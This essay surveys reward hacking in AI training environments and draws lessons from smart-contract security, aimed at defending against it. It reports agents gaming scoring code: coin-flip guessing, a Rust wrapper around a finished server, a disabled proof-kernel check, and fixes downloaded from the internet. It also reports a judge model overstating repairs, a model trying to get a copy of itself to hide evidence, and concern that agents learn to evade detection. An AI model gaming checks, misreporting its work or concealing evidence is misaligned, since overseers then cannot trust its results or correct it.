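Another rule is that an agent should not profit from returning to where it started. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game that gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Certora's rule against profitable round trips at Balancer addresses the same kind of fault. One way to satisfy such a rule is to reward changes in a measure of progress, Φ. If later rewards are not discounted, going from state s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a loop back to the starting point earns zero.

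A simpler repair is a cap that rewards each block only once. Borrowing caps limit losses in the same way, but there seems to be no controlled test of caps in training, so the support for them comes from smart contracts and arithmetic.

Contracts that are sound alone can fail together, and so can the terms of a reward. In one of Avalon-M1's environments, the agent had to write a program that tells valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The scoring multiplied the share of valid items it got right by the share of invalid items it got right, so that answering "valid" every time would earn nothing. But someone who answers "valid" with probability g earns g(1 − g), which is a quarter when g is one half:

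| Answers | Valid items right | Invalid items right | Product | Sum minus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "valid" | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mostly right | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| All right | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A simulated coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine program. The developers replaced such products with Youden's J, the measure in the last column, under which guessing at any rate g earns g + (1 − g) − 1 = 0 on average. Youden's J can still fail if the code also raises negative scores to zero. In a group with one valid and one invalid item, a coin-flipper then averages a quarter again.

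### Attacking the reward before training

Contract developers run fuzzers against their code and pay outsiders to report flaws. Developers of training environments now use models to do something similar. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searched coding environments for loopholes. The developers fixed the loopholes and reran the agent until it found no more.

When one attacker stops finding loopholes, another may still find some, as Rajan's two attackers illustrate. Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weak attacker can still be useful. They had a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attack and repair the scoring code for 102 command-line tasks over up to 15 rounds, then had stronger models try to cheat. Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. When Opus 5 could read the scoring code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%. The repairs worked much less well if the weaker model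 couldn't see the scoring code, and the final figure was then 91.2%.

Repairs can also do damage. Opus 5's rate of honest success ended at 71.2% when Zeng and colleagues left out the steps that tested each repair against legitimate solutions, and at 91.2% when they included them. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests a model wrote failed on the correct fix. In one run, a model acting as judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

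Avalon-M1's developers audited their environments before training and still merged 305 fixes during the run. They conclude that training exposes flaws more thoroughly than any other audit, since many kinds of flaw first appeared in the agents' behavior.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a public bounty for flaws in reward code. The smart contract record gives mixed support for bounties, since Euler's bounty did not uncover its bug. Paid experts help with repairs but don't fix everything. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its tasks, and that his attacker then fooled 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled from the new version.

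### Restricting what programs can express

The smart contract languages Clarity and Scilla prevent some flaws by omitting certain features. There seems to be no direct evidence that writing reward code in such a language reduces gaming. Most scoring code has to run tests, read files and parse output, so a restricted language might suit only the final calculation, such as the four lines above.

The evidence concerns restrictions on the agent's own code. Some of Avalon-M1's tasks required a program written from scratch in Rust. One submission was a short Rust program that started a finished Python server. The developers had meant to prevent this by limiting what a submission could do while running, but those limits had never taken effect. They now check each program when they build it, forbidding Rust's "unsafe" features, which let code bypass the language's guarantees, and rejecting any program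 that can start another one.

Restrictions help only if the agent can't switch them off. Lean is a language for writing proofs, which are checked by a small trusted program called the kernel. In one task that Rajan attacked, the grader accepted a false proof because the submission had disabled the kernel's check.

### Several checks that fail in different ways

On 22 February 2026 Buterin returned to the definition of theft he had given after The DAO. According to Shibu's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*, he defined security as minimising "the divergence between the user's intent, and the actual behavior of the system". Even sending 1 ETH to "Bob" is ambiguous, because the system has only an address, and Bob may have lost the key to it. Since nobody can state an intention completely, Buterin recommends that users state it in several overlapping ways, and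 that the system act only when these match. A wallet might simulate a transaction and show the result, enforce a spending limit and ask for a second signature.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent* reports that Buterin connected this with early work on AI safety and the difficulty of defining goals. He also suggested using a language model as one of the checks, because it approximates common sense, but never as the only one.

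Reward code can follow the same approach. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), about a model for command-line work, describes three layers: cleaning the environment beforehand, blocking forbidden actions as they happen, and reviewing the record afterwards. If three independent checks each wrongly pass 20% of fakes, only 0.8% get past all three. Requiring an answer to pass every check also rejects some honest work. If each check passes 95% of good answers, about 86% pass all three.

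The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which isn't true of two bridge verifiers that query the same nodes. Rajan's reviewers were all models from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person. OpenAI used both models and people. Its engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and the review led by models marked 200. The engineers named insufficient tests as the main fault more than twice as often, so they added information that the models had missed.

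### Scores that look too good

Kelp's quick pause blocked further thefts, while nobody at Ronin noticed the theft for days. In training, a sudden high score is the equivalent of a large withdrawal. Every one to three days, Avalon-M1's developers rebuilt the work behind the three best attempts in each environment. The compiler with the table of answers had scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate one. The developers also looked for many attempts with the same score, a sign of a constant answer. In one environment, 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74.

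Watching the average reward is not enough to detect hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained small neural networks with a faulty check, and the share of answers that passed rose while the share that were correct eventually fell. The training signal did not show the decline. Independently checking a larger share of the faulty answers reduced the final rate of hacks.

Designers can also plant a loophole and record which agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known loopholes to command-line tasks, so a program can detect their use without anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour.

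Stopping a training run is easier than stopping a blockchain, but the agent may already have learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that removing examples of cheating from the data before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout the reinforcement learning. Penalties for detected cheating also let real performance recover. There is no comparable evidence on automatically pausing training when scores are unusually high, and doing so could also interrupt real progress.

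### Does hardening only hide the gaming?

An agent that stops cheating visibly may have learned to evade detection. For this reason, METR argues that it might become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation, and OpenAI had reported cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

Avalon-M1's agents changed methods when the developers blocked a reward hack. After the developers removed the projects' later history from one environment, agents downloaded the repository or the fix from the internet in 24 of the 66 attempts in one audit. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The agents did this openly, so the logs show that they switched hacks but not that they concealed them.

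The objection is strongest against penalties that depend on detection, because an undetected fake still earns the full reward. It is weaker against changes that make a fake worthless, such as using new inputs for each grading. Some evidence also suggests that penalties do more than shift cheating elsewhere. In Countdown-Code's tests, larger penalties reduced cheating on two sets of programming problems outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. These rates exclude any cheating that the researchers could not detect.

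Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on their repaired environments, so their results show only that the environments became harder to exploit. The harm from leaving them unrepaired is also uncertain. Rajan cites one preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests hurt training. It found a difference of only 0.20 points on problems outside the training set.

### Tasks that need judgement

Counting passed tests suits a task with a definite right answer. Helpful replies and fair decisions don't have one, and Buterin's 2016 post for the Ethereum Foundation argued that nobody can prove fairness as a theorem. Asking people to judge results avoids writing the rule down, but people can be fooled too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object.

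Models are cheaper judges, but they have similar weaknesses. In 61 cases where Rajan's judge predicted that a new test would catch an exploit and he could run the test to check, the judge was right 31 times. For tasks that depend on a judge, the lessons from contracts apply only to the surrounding code. That code can stop an agent from changing the judge's instructions or resubmitting the same answer until it gets a lenient verdict, but it can't make the verdict right.

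Even numerical scoring can depend on judgement. One scientific task that Rajan tested requires a map of magnetic susceptibility, and its grader accepts a correct map with every value multiplied by 1.34. He repaired four similar graders but not this one, because an expert in the field has to decide how much error to allow in the method.
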